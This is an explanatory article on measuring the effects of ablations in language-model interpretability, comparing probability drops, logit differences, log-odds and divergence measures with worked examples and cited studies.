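# Measuring the effect of an ablation: next-token probability and changes in generated text

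## What is an ablation, and in what two ways is its effect read?

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers switch off one part of a trained language model and see what happens to its output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's parts produce its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, liken it to standard methods in neuroscience. Researchers read the effect in two main ways. They measure how far the probability of the model's preferred next word falls, or they let the model write and check whether the text changes. The two readings often agree, but the next word can stay the same after a large fall in probability or change after a tiny one.

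### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models do this with the transformer architecture, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes in a few equations.

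The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so in "The princess lost" the vector at "lost" can contain information about "princess". A feed-forward network, whose individual units are called neurons, then processes each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

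After the last layer the model multiplies the running total at the final position by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one raw score per token, the logit. Since the running total is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one contribution from every part that wrote into the stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. (Many models rescale the total just before the multiplication, which complicates the bookkeeping a little.)

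A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. It follows that only differences between logits matter: adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. It also follows that when one token's logit goes down, every other token's probability goes up, although the other logits have stayed where they were.

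Generating text also requires a rule for picking each token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) names the two usual rules: greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability, and sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the new token is added to the end of the prompt and the model runs again on the longer text, repeating until the text is finished. Greedy decoding gives the same text each time for the same prompt, but sampling generally does not.

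Sampling usually comes with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between logits, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature changes the odds between two tokens more when one is already much more likely than the other. If their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.04, lowering T from 1 to 0.3 raises the odds from 22.5 to 1 to about 32,000 to 1. If they are 0.30 and 0.28, the odds rise only from 1.07 to 1.26.

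### Switching off a component

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off alone, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. It can also be a feature direction, which is a direction in the running total that a second network has learned to pick out because the model seems to use it for something in particular. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads, neurons and features that respond more strongly to stories than to other prose. They found 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features in Llama-3.1-8B, which they switched off in sets. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers it computes with, into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. They then switched off single pieces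 or groups of them.

Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, then running the rest of the model as usual. The choice of replacement affects the result. The model is not retrained, so the remaining parts keep their weights, but every later layer receives a running total that lacks the component's original output. The ablation therefore affects the logits both directly, through the lost contribution, and indirectly, through the changes it causes in later layers. Measuring the final output captures both effects combined. The model without the ablation is called the intact model, and the model with it the ablated model.

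### Reading the probability, reading the text

The probability drop takes one position in a text and one token, the top token, to which the intact model gives the highest probability there:

probability drop = p(top token) in the intact model − p(same token) in the ablated model

The subtraction uses the probability of the same token in both runs, even if the ablated model assigns a higher probability to another token. It can also measure the effect of removing words from the prompt instead of ablating a component, as Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* does.

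Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, ablate pieces of a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one piece of a feed-forward matrix lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. Ablating a group of attention pieces in the last layer has a much smaller effect, lowering the probability from 0.547 to 0.498.

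We can't tell from these figures alone what the model would write next. A token with a probability of 0.158 can still be the most likely one if the remaining probability is spread across enough other tokens. In the same experiment, ablating a group of attention pieces in an earlier layer lowered the bracket's probability to 0.015, and the most likely token was then an end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056.

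It therefore makes sense to check separately for flips, which are positions where the ablated model's most likely token differs from the intact model's. A flip is binary, unlike the drop in probability. After "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586, and ablating a single piece of an attention matrix makes "his" the top prediction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*) used the flip as a measure in its own right. They ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", swapped in an internal vector from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the most likely answer changed, for instance from France to Italy.

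A flip still concerns only one token. To measure the change in generated text, researchers have the intact and the ablated model each continue the prompt for a sentence or a page, then compare the results. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a story about repairing a bicycle. The intact model wrote a first-person story about a swerve, a pothole and a fall. When the researchers switched off the features tied to characters and their experience, the model began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience" and went on to give instructions. One pair of texts is weak evidence, but the effect also appeared on average across their prompts. Ablating all 1,211 story-related features lowered the rating for the presence of characters by 1.53 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.06 for random sets of the same size. Language models gave the ratings, and Liu and colleagues had checked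 their scores against human ones.

The two readings also differ in which earlier tokens the model predicts from. Experimenters usually measure probabilities over a longer stretch with teacher forcing, in which they fix a text in advance and the model predicts each token from the fixed tokens before it. A poor prediction at the tenth token doesn't affect the eleventh, because the model is given the tenth token from the fixed text. Generated text comes from free generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a poor choice can affect the tokens that follow.

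Chang and Bergen (2025) used both measures in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They had found a small set of parameters that can by itself predict the next token from only the current one. In one model, this set made up 0.17% of the parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They first tested the models' predictions with teacher forcing on 1.2 million tokens of web text. Removing such a set made the predictions much worse, while removing a random set of equal size had almost no effect. They then sampled text from the models at a temperature of 0.30. Without the set, the output degenerated into one token repeated over and over. The two measures agree here, as one would expect when the damage is so severe.

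### What researchers want the measures for

One use of ablation is to rank a model's components by the size of the effect, which gives researchers a rough order in which to study them. A model has far more components than anyone can study by hand. McGrath and colleagues ranked the layers of a model with 7 billion parameters this way. They ablated each layer in turn on a collection of factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much the logit of the most likely token changed.

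Another use of ablation is to test a claimed mechanism. If a neuron does a particular job, switching it off should disrupt that job and leave others intact. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model that fills in Sudoku-style puzzles. The claim was that particular neurons in the final layer commit the model to writing a digit in one particular cell. The test used 1,000 puzzle positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit. Replacing the output of the neurons for one cell with its average cut the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59 and its logit by 11.4. The logit for the other cell rose slightly, by 0.66. This contrast makes the result persuasive, since crude damage to the model would probably have hurt both cells. Even so, as Chang and Bergen point out, an ablation can show only that a mechanism is necessary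 for a behaviour. The mechanism may not be sufficient, because it may rely on other parts of the model.

Researchers also want to predict how removing a part will change a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that switching off story-related components could help where a plain procedural answer is wanted, as in technical writing, or where storytelling might manipulate the reader. In these cases, what matters is the text the model generates. Measuring a drop in next-token probability takes one run of the intact model and one of the ablated model. Studying generated text takes more work, because each new token needs another run and someone then has to judge whether two passages differ in a way that matters. Researchers may therefore be tempted to use the probability drop as a proxy for changes in the text.

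### Two constructed prompts

Two cases with invented numbers show why that can go wrong. For simplicity, the ablation in both lowers only the top token's logit, whereas a real ablation shifts many logits at once.

On prompt A the next word is nearly certain, as at the end of a familiar saying. The top token has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up has 0.04. The ablation lowers the top token's logit by 2. In the softmax, this multiplies the top token's share by exp(−2), or about 0.135, reducing it from 0.90 to 0.122. The other tokens' shares still total 0.10, so dividing by the new total of 0.222 gives the top token a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.18.

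On prompt B, many words could plausibly come next. The top token has probability 0.30, the runner-up has 0.28, and the remaining 0.42 is spread thinly over many tokens. This time the ablation lowers the top token's logit by only 0.1. Multiplying 0.30 by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, gives 0.271. Dividing by the new total of 0.971 gives the top token a probability of 0.279 and the runner-up 0.288.

| | Intact model | Ablated model |
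|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, top token | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Prompt A, runner-up | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Prompt A, all other tokens | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Prompt B, top token | 0.30 | 0.279 |
| Prompt B, runner-up | 0.28 | 0.288 |
| Prompt B, all other tokens | 0.42 | 0.432 |

The probability drop is 0.35 on prompt A and 0.021 on prompt B, about seventeen times smaller. Yet greedy decoding picks a different token only on prompt B, because the margin, the gap between the top token and the runner-up, was wide on A and very narrow on B.

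When text is sampled at a temperature of 1, the ablation's effect is instead easier to see on prompt A than on prompt B. On prompt A, the intact model would write the top token 90 times in 100 and the ablated model 55 times, a difference noticeable in a few dozen samples. On prompt B, the count would fall from 30 in 100 to 28, and it would take thousands of samples to distinguish that from chance.

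## How is the probability drop computed, and on which scale should it be reported?

Every measure of an ablation's effect on the next token is the difference between the intact and ablated models in a chosen number that summarises the output at one position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's effect this way for any summary number. The usual choices it lists include the probability of the correct next token and the gap in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect token. The probability drop is the simplest measure, but the same loss of logit can produce a large or tiny drop, depending on the starting probability.

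### Which token to follow

The probability drop can be measured on the intact model's top token or, if the prompt has one, on the correct answer. Using the top token requires no answer key, so it works on any text, including a story that has no right continuation. The two tokens are the same when the model answers correctly. When the model is wrong, a drop in the top token's probability means that the component was supporting a mistake. The correct answer may then have too little probability for a drop to show, since a token at 0.02 can lose no more than 0.02.

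An experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, illustrates the difference. Their model, Llama-2-7b-chat, completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" at a probability of 96.3%. When they described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top token. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its value from the earlier run, which raised "California" to 37.3% and made it the top token again. Tracking the correct answer shows this rise of about 20 points, while tracking the token that was on top before the replacement would show only the head's effect on "San Francisco", the wrong answer.

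Many researchers avoid the problem by dropping prompts that the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model completed correctly with a probability above 50% when the instructions did not forbid the answer. In an arithmetic experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) discarded every prompt on which the model's top token was wrong. The results then hold only for prompts that the model already handles well.

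Sometimes several tokens count as the answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes". For a task in which any later year is correct, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the correct years and subtracts those of the incorrect ones.

An answer may also be several tokens long. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), on models that read values off bar charts, scores the whole number by teacher forcing and sums the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum is the log-probability of the whole number, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the same property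 in a related measure, the log-probability of the next word minus its log-probability after one earlier word's contribution to the logits is removed.

### The formulas

In the table below, p is the followed token's probability in the intact model and p′ its probability in the ablated model. The corresponding logits are z and z′, and the subscript r marks a named rival, here the runner-up. Sums run over the whole vocabulary, and logarithms are natural. The last two columns apply each formula to the constructed prompts A and B, where the ablation lowers only the top token's logit.

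| Measure | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability drop | p − p′ | 0.35 | 0.021 |
| Relative drop | (p − p′) / p | 0.39 | 0.069 |
| Log-probability drop | ln p − ln p′ | 0.49 | 0.071 |
| Log-odds drop | ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] | 2 | 0.1 |
| Logit drop | z − z′ | 2 | 0.1 |
| Drop in logit difference | (z − zᵣ) − (z′ − z′ᵣ) | 2 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ) | 0.29 | 0.001 |
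| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(pᵢ − p′ᵢ) | 0.35 | 0.021 |

The relative drop is the same for a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 as for one from 0.8 to 0.4. It becomes unstable when the denominator is very small. Zhang and Nanda traced an extremely sharp peak in one set of arithmetic results to this instability, because the measure divided by the correct answer's probability on an altered prompt, which was usually tiny. An ablation study can have the same problem if the intact model gives the correct answer a very low probability. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would be a 900% change.

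The log-probability drop also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is small when both are close to 1, even if the logit falls a lot.

Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token's raw logit can drop without its probability changing. For example, an ablation that subtracts 2 from every logit would register as a drop of 2 on this scale but leave all the probabilities the same. If an ablation instead adds 2 to the logit of every other token, the measured token's probability falls even though its logit doesn't change.

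Subtracting the logit of a rival token, zᵣ, removes this ambiguity. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the sum cancels and z − zᵣ equals ln(p / pᵣ), as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) derives. On prompt A the logit difference falls from 3.11 to 1.11. On prompt B it falls from 0.069 to −0.031, so the runner-up is now more probable than the original top token. But the logit difference ignores all other tokens. Suppose a different ablation on prompt A lowered the logits of both the top token and the runner-up by 5. Their difference would still be 3.11, but the top token's probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.09.

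Log-odds compare the followed token's probability with the combined probability of all other tokens. In terms of logits, they equal z − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where z is the followed token's logit and the sum is over every other token. Computing them doesn't require choosing a specific token to compare against, but a drop in log-odds doesn't show which other token gained probability.

KL divergence and total variation measure change across the whole distribution. On prompts A and B, total variation equals the probability drop because only one token loses probability. In general it is at least as large as the drop, since it also includes shifts among the other tokens. A flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin in probability. KL divergence weights each token's log-ratio by its probability in the intact model, so tokens that were likely before the ablation dominate it.

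Neither measure shows where the probability went. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, scored groups of feature directions in Gemma 2 2B by KL divergence and also looked at the top five tokens. On a prompt asking for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they ablated a group tied to China, the top tokens were "Madrid" at 39%, "Warsaw" at 10% and "Rome" at 9.5%. After they ablated a group tied to capital cities, the top tokens were "the" at 12%, "China" at 6.7% and "Beijing" at 6.4%. "Beijing" lost more than 90 percentage points both times. The list of top tokens, unlike any single number in the table, shows that the first ablation left the model naming capitals and the second did not.

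KL divergence also becomes infinite if the ablated model gives zero probability to a token that the intact model allows. In theory, softmax never yields an exact zero, but computers round very small numbers down to zero, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for this reason in Pythia-160M, a small open model. One alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, so it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693.

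### Equal losses of logit, unequal drops

Suppose an ablation lowers the top token's logit by 2 on four prompts and leaves the other logits unchanged. The prompts differ only in the top token's initial probability.

| Probability before | Probability after | Drop in points | Relative drop | Log-probability drop | Log-odds drop | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 2 | 0.004 |
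| 0.90 | 0.549 | 35 | 39% | 0.49 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.119 | 38 | 76% | 1.43 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 4 | 86% | 1.96 | 2 | 0.056 |

For a small loss c, the drop is roughly c × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50, 0.09 at 0.90, 0.05 at 0.05 and 0.001 at 0.999. For a loss of 2, the largest possible drop is 46 percentage points, which occurs when the token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

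This matters when averaging over prompts. The mean drop in the table is 19.5 points, and 94% of it comes from the two middle rows. An average drop therefore mostly reflects prompts with mid-range starting probabilities, and it can rank components in the wrong order. For example, if one component lowers the top logit by 4 on prompts at 0.999 and another lowers it by 1 on prompts at 0.50, the drops are 5 and 23 points. The second component ranks much higher, even though its effect on the logit is a quarter as large.

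Other scales are also biased. Averaging log-probability drops gives more weight to prompts on which the top token was already unlikely. KL divergence rises and falls much as the probability drop does. *Learning to Infer* (2026), a theoretical paper on statistical inference, proves a bound that helps explain this. If no logit moves by more than c, the KL divergence is at most exp(2c) times (1 − the highest probability). When the top token starts at 0.999 and c is 2, the bound is 0.055, and the value in the table is well below it.

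Averaging can also hide effects of opposite sign. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so a component that raises the correct answer on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest scores zero, whatever the scale.

The compression at both ends also occurs in real data. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples. The paper used a difference of log-probabilities because shifts in probability would be negligible in that range. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several scales for a contrast between animate and inanimate words and chose the average logit difference, partly because the probability-based scores bunched together.

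### The case for log-odds

Only the log-odds column is constant in the table, and Wang and colleagues prove that it must be. If s is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the other tokens, the followed token's probability is exp(z) / (exp(z) + s) and its odds are exp(z) / s. Adding c to z multiplies the odds by exp(c), so the log-odds rise by c, whatever their starting value.

They argue against the alternatives using the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. This is a change of less than one percentage point in probability and only 0.01 in log-probability, but 9.22 in logits. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% (they mistakenly print 0.00001%) is the same size in logits. That fall is also large in log-probability, but it is again less than one percentage point in probability. They argue that since the model has to produce those 9.22 logits somehow, a scale on which the change barely shows is a poor guide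 to its internal workings.

Another advantage of log-odds is that contributions to them can add up. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which models how often language models follow instructions as the load grows, explains that log-odds are useful in general because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions need not. In the bracket experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues, ablating the two feed-forward pieces separately lowered the probability by 0.389 and 0.304. These drops add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability of 0.547, whereas ablating both together lowered it by 0.501. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 when summed before rounding, and the joint drop is 3.22.

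Such close agreement is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues split Llama-2-7b-chat into 1,057 components and changed only each component's direct contribution to the output, keeping the outputs of later layers fixed. For small sets, the sum of the separate log-odds effects was close to the joint effect, but for larger sets the joint effect was bigger than the sum. The proof also covers only a change in a single logit, while real ablations change thousands.

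### How the scale can change a finding

Zhang and Nanda tested whether any of this affects conclusions about a real model. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts about facts, with a different answer for each prompt in a pair. Their running example is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. They run the model on the original prompt and store its internal activations.
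2. They run it on a corrupted prompt, in which they have either replaced the subject with another one or added random noise to the vectors that represent it.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but restore the stored outputs of the feed-forward networks in five neighbouring layers at one token position, and measure how far the correct answer recovers.

This experiment restores activations rather than ablating them. A strong recovery means that the restored outputs are enough to bring the answer back, whereas an ablation tests whether the model can produce the answer without them. The scales are computed the same way in both cases, but the ratios below may not hold for ablations.

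Meng and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that the model recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject. To examine this hypothesis, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided the sum by the total for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

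When another subject replaces the original, the last token matters over four times as much as the middle ones if the effect is measured in probability, but only slightly more if it is measured in logit difference. When noise is used instead, the two scales rank the positions differently. This makes a claim about location look fragile if it rests on probability alone. The comparison doesn't show which scale is right about the model, because nobody has independent evidence of where it recalls the fact.

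Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference mainly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, they studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the correct name less likely. On the corrupted prompts, that name had a probability of 0.03, so restoring such a head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and did not stand out from the other heads. Both stood out when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide the effect of ablating such a head, because the ablation raises the probability of the right answer, which has little room to rise if it is already near 1.

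*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides more recent evidence that the choice matters, using the same model and the same kind of sentence. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, each meant to find the set of connections responsible for the behaviour. Of these, 7,561 yielded a statement about where in the model the behaviour is computed and how many components share the computation. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. Fixing the metric made more difference than fixing any other single choice, reducing this to 59.4%, while fixing the type of ablation reduced it only to 70.1%.

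The result supports the general worry more than any particular scale. Mahale studied one model and one task, and plain probability was not among his four metrics. His selection rule also rejected 68% of the runs scored by logit difference but almost none of those scored by a metric called comprehensiveness, so the rule may explain part of the effect of the choice of metric.

### Logit difference as the usual choice

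Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, turned such findings into practical advice. They write mostly from experience, but the arithmetic behind their main point is easy to check. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They prefer logit difference because each component's addition to the residual stream changes it by a definite amount, apart from the final rescaling. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name scores 1 on this scale on every prompt, while its score in probability would vary with the output of the other components.

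They also warn against using binary measures, such as whether the top token is correct, for exploration. Usually many components contribute to an answer and none determines it alone. If the top token leads by 2 logits, removing a component that contributes 1.9 leaves it on top, so a binary measure shows no effect. If the lead is only 0.1, removing a component that contributes 0.2 changes the top token, so the measure shows the maximum effect. They consider binary measures suitable for confirming that a proposed set of components is sufficient for the task, because the question then is whether the model still gets the answer right.

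Logit difference also isolates the choice between two answers, which log-odds do not. Zhang and Nanda describe a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Ablating it would lower the log-odds of "Mary" but leave the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, because the head plays no part in choosing between them.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference but acknowledge its weaknesses. It can shrink because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose, so they advise looking at both logits separately. Nonspecific damage to the model can also distort it. In a restoration experiment, the corrupted model tends to favour the wrong answer, so any damage that evens out the probabilities looks like a partial recovery. By the same reasoning, an ablation that merely flattens the distribution will look like the loss of a specific piece of knowledge.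 They suggest computing several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and putting more trust in a result that holds on all of them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely follows this advice, with adjustments. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding the components behind a behaviour, uses logit difference in its own studies unless it states otherwise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses logit difference where the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and a difference of probabilities elsewhere. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question. This is meant to catch components that help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

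*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports its results, including those for heads whose output it replaces with an average, as shifts in the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False". But it applies softmax to those two tokens alone, so the difference equals tanh(d/2), where d is their logit difference. The score therefore does not measure probability that moves from these two tokens to others. Because tanh flattens as the logit difference grows, averaging the shifts over prompts again gives more weight to prompts on which the two answers were close.

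### The case for plain probability

The main argument for plain probability is that sampling uses it. At a temperature of 1, the drop on prompt A means 35 fewer appearances in 100 samples. In the row that starts at 0.999, losing 2 logits means that some other token appears about 7 times in 1,000 instead of once. On the log-odds scale, this change is the same size as a fall from 0.50 to 0.12, which a reader would notice after a handful of samples. Treating the two changes alike is reasonable for studying how the component works, but not for predicting what the model will write.

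*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) changes how a model writes by adding a fixed, learned number to each token's logit. The effect of that number on the token's probability depends on the preceding text, so the paper measures the average shift in log-probability after softmax at the positions where the token appears. *Beyond Patching* reports a difference of probabilities alongside the logit difference because the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare.

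The argument depends on the temperature, however. At a temperature of 0.3, the top token on prompt A is almost certain in the intact model, and it is still 41 times as likely as the runner-up in the ablated one. If no other token comes close to the runner-up, the probability drop shrinks from 0.35 to 0.02 or 0.03. A probability drop meant to describe sampled text therefore has to be computed at the sampling temperature. Logit differences are easier to convert, because they only need to be divided by the temperature.

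Researchers can avoid committing to one scale by reporting the followed token's probability before and after the ablation, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. Readers can then calculate the absolute, relative, log-probability and log-odds drops. If the runner-up's two probabilities are also reported, readers can calculate the logit difference as well. They can't calculate the other measures from an average drop alone, because it doesn't include the starting probabilities.

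## Does a large drop show that the component is important?

Ablating a component can cause a large drop even if the component does nothing specific for the prediction, and only a small drop even if it contributes a lot. Changing the scale doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from the ablation itself. The replacement output can cause errors in later layers, and later layers can make up for part of what is missing. When the model gives its top token a high probability, almost any damage lowers that probability.

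### What goes in the component's place

An ablation has to replace the component's output with something, and each replacement tests something different.

- **Zero ablation** uses zeros. It measures what happens when the component adds nothing to the residual stream.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over many prompts. Any part of the output that is the same on every prompt survives, so the drop reflects only what varies.
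- **Resample ablation** uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Later layers receive a realistic output, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses the output on a version of the same prompt with one detail changed, such as a name. It measures how much the component contributes through that detail.
- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses a single constant. They choose it so that the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to the intact model's, on average over the prompts of a task. It measures how well the rest of the model can do with no information from the component about the current prompt.

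Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion removes information that later layers need, while "spoofing" gives them false or contradictory information. In their example, a model has two possible inputs, each with a different right answer, and depends on one component to tell them apart. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 100%. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each answer 50%, a drop of 50 percentage points. If the component's output comes from the other input, the model gives the right answer 0%, a drop of 100 points, half of which is due to the false information.

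To see how much this matters in a real model, they ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks in GPT-2 small. The model had to choose which of two names correctly ends a sentence, a task on which Zhang and Nanda had also studied it. For the counterfactual version, they replaced the names with others chosen at random. The table gives the mean effect of an ablation under each method, measured as the KL divergence from the intact model, and the rank correlation between each method's ranking of components and the counterfactual ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are the same.

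| Replacement | Mean effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks components noticeably differently from counterfactual ablation, and its average effect is about 17 times that of optimal ablation. Li and Janson argue that the excess over optimal ablation is entirely due to spoofing. They prove that optimal ablation has the smallest effect of any method that picks a replacement without regard to the prompt. The expected loss under such a method is an average over fixed constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The best constant carries no more information about the prompt than any other constant, so on their account missing information can't explain the extra harm done by other replacements.

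However, the smallest effect isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every prompt of the task, and the model could not do the task without that vector. Mean and optimal ablation would both give this head an effect of zero, because a constant can replace its output perfectly, but zero ablation would detect its effect. The counterfactual ranking in the table isn't a ground truth either. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods when researchers can construct suitable pairs of prompts, but it measures only the details that differ within a pair.

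The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that help a model continue an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They ablated one such head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and looked at where the model's predictions got worse. Places that called for the next item in a sequence accounted for 27% of the total harm with mean ablation and 30% with resample ablation.

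Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effect of changing the replacement values can depend on the task. They used fast approximations to ablation to search for the connections between components that matter most to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When the task was to complete a year later than the one in the prompt, replacement with an average selected 28 connections, and replacement with values from an altered prompt selected only 16 of those 28. When the task was to make a verb agree with its noun, the two methods selected 24 and 25 connections, with 24 in common.

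They also found that a component's effect varies widely between prompts of the same kind. When they ablated single connections in GPT-2 small without approximation, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was often about half of its mean, so a drop on one prompt is weak evidence about the next. The set of connections that a search selects is even less stable. Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time, again using approximations, which add their own noise. On average across three models and three tasks, two of the resulting sets shared about 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They recommend that researchers report this overlap, and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a set stable.

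### When later layers make up for the loss

A drop can be too small for a different reason, and explaining it requires distinguishing a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a token's logit at the end of the model. Researchers can calculate it without ablating anything, by multiplying that output by the model's final matrix while holding the final rescaling fixed. The total effect, which a probability drop reflects, is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and run every later layer on the changed input.

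One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two in most cases, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. McGrath and colleagues compared the two in their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, tracking the logit of the top token. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They traced this to two responses in later layers:

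1. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the top token. In one example they ablated layer 18 and layer 20 compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.
2. Late feed-forward layers often lower the logit of the top token. When the attention layer that promoted the token was gone, they lowered it less.

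Either response can reduce a component's total effect to zero. Suppose a component adds 3 to a logit, so its direct effect is 3. If a later component adds 3 whenever the first is missing, ablating the first doesn't change the output. The same is true if a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added, because the ablation removes both the addition and the subtraction.

In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the compensation was only partial. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose that on prompt A a component directly adds 2 to the top token's logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when the component is ablated. The net loss is then 0.6, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Without the compensation, it would fall to 0.55.

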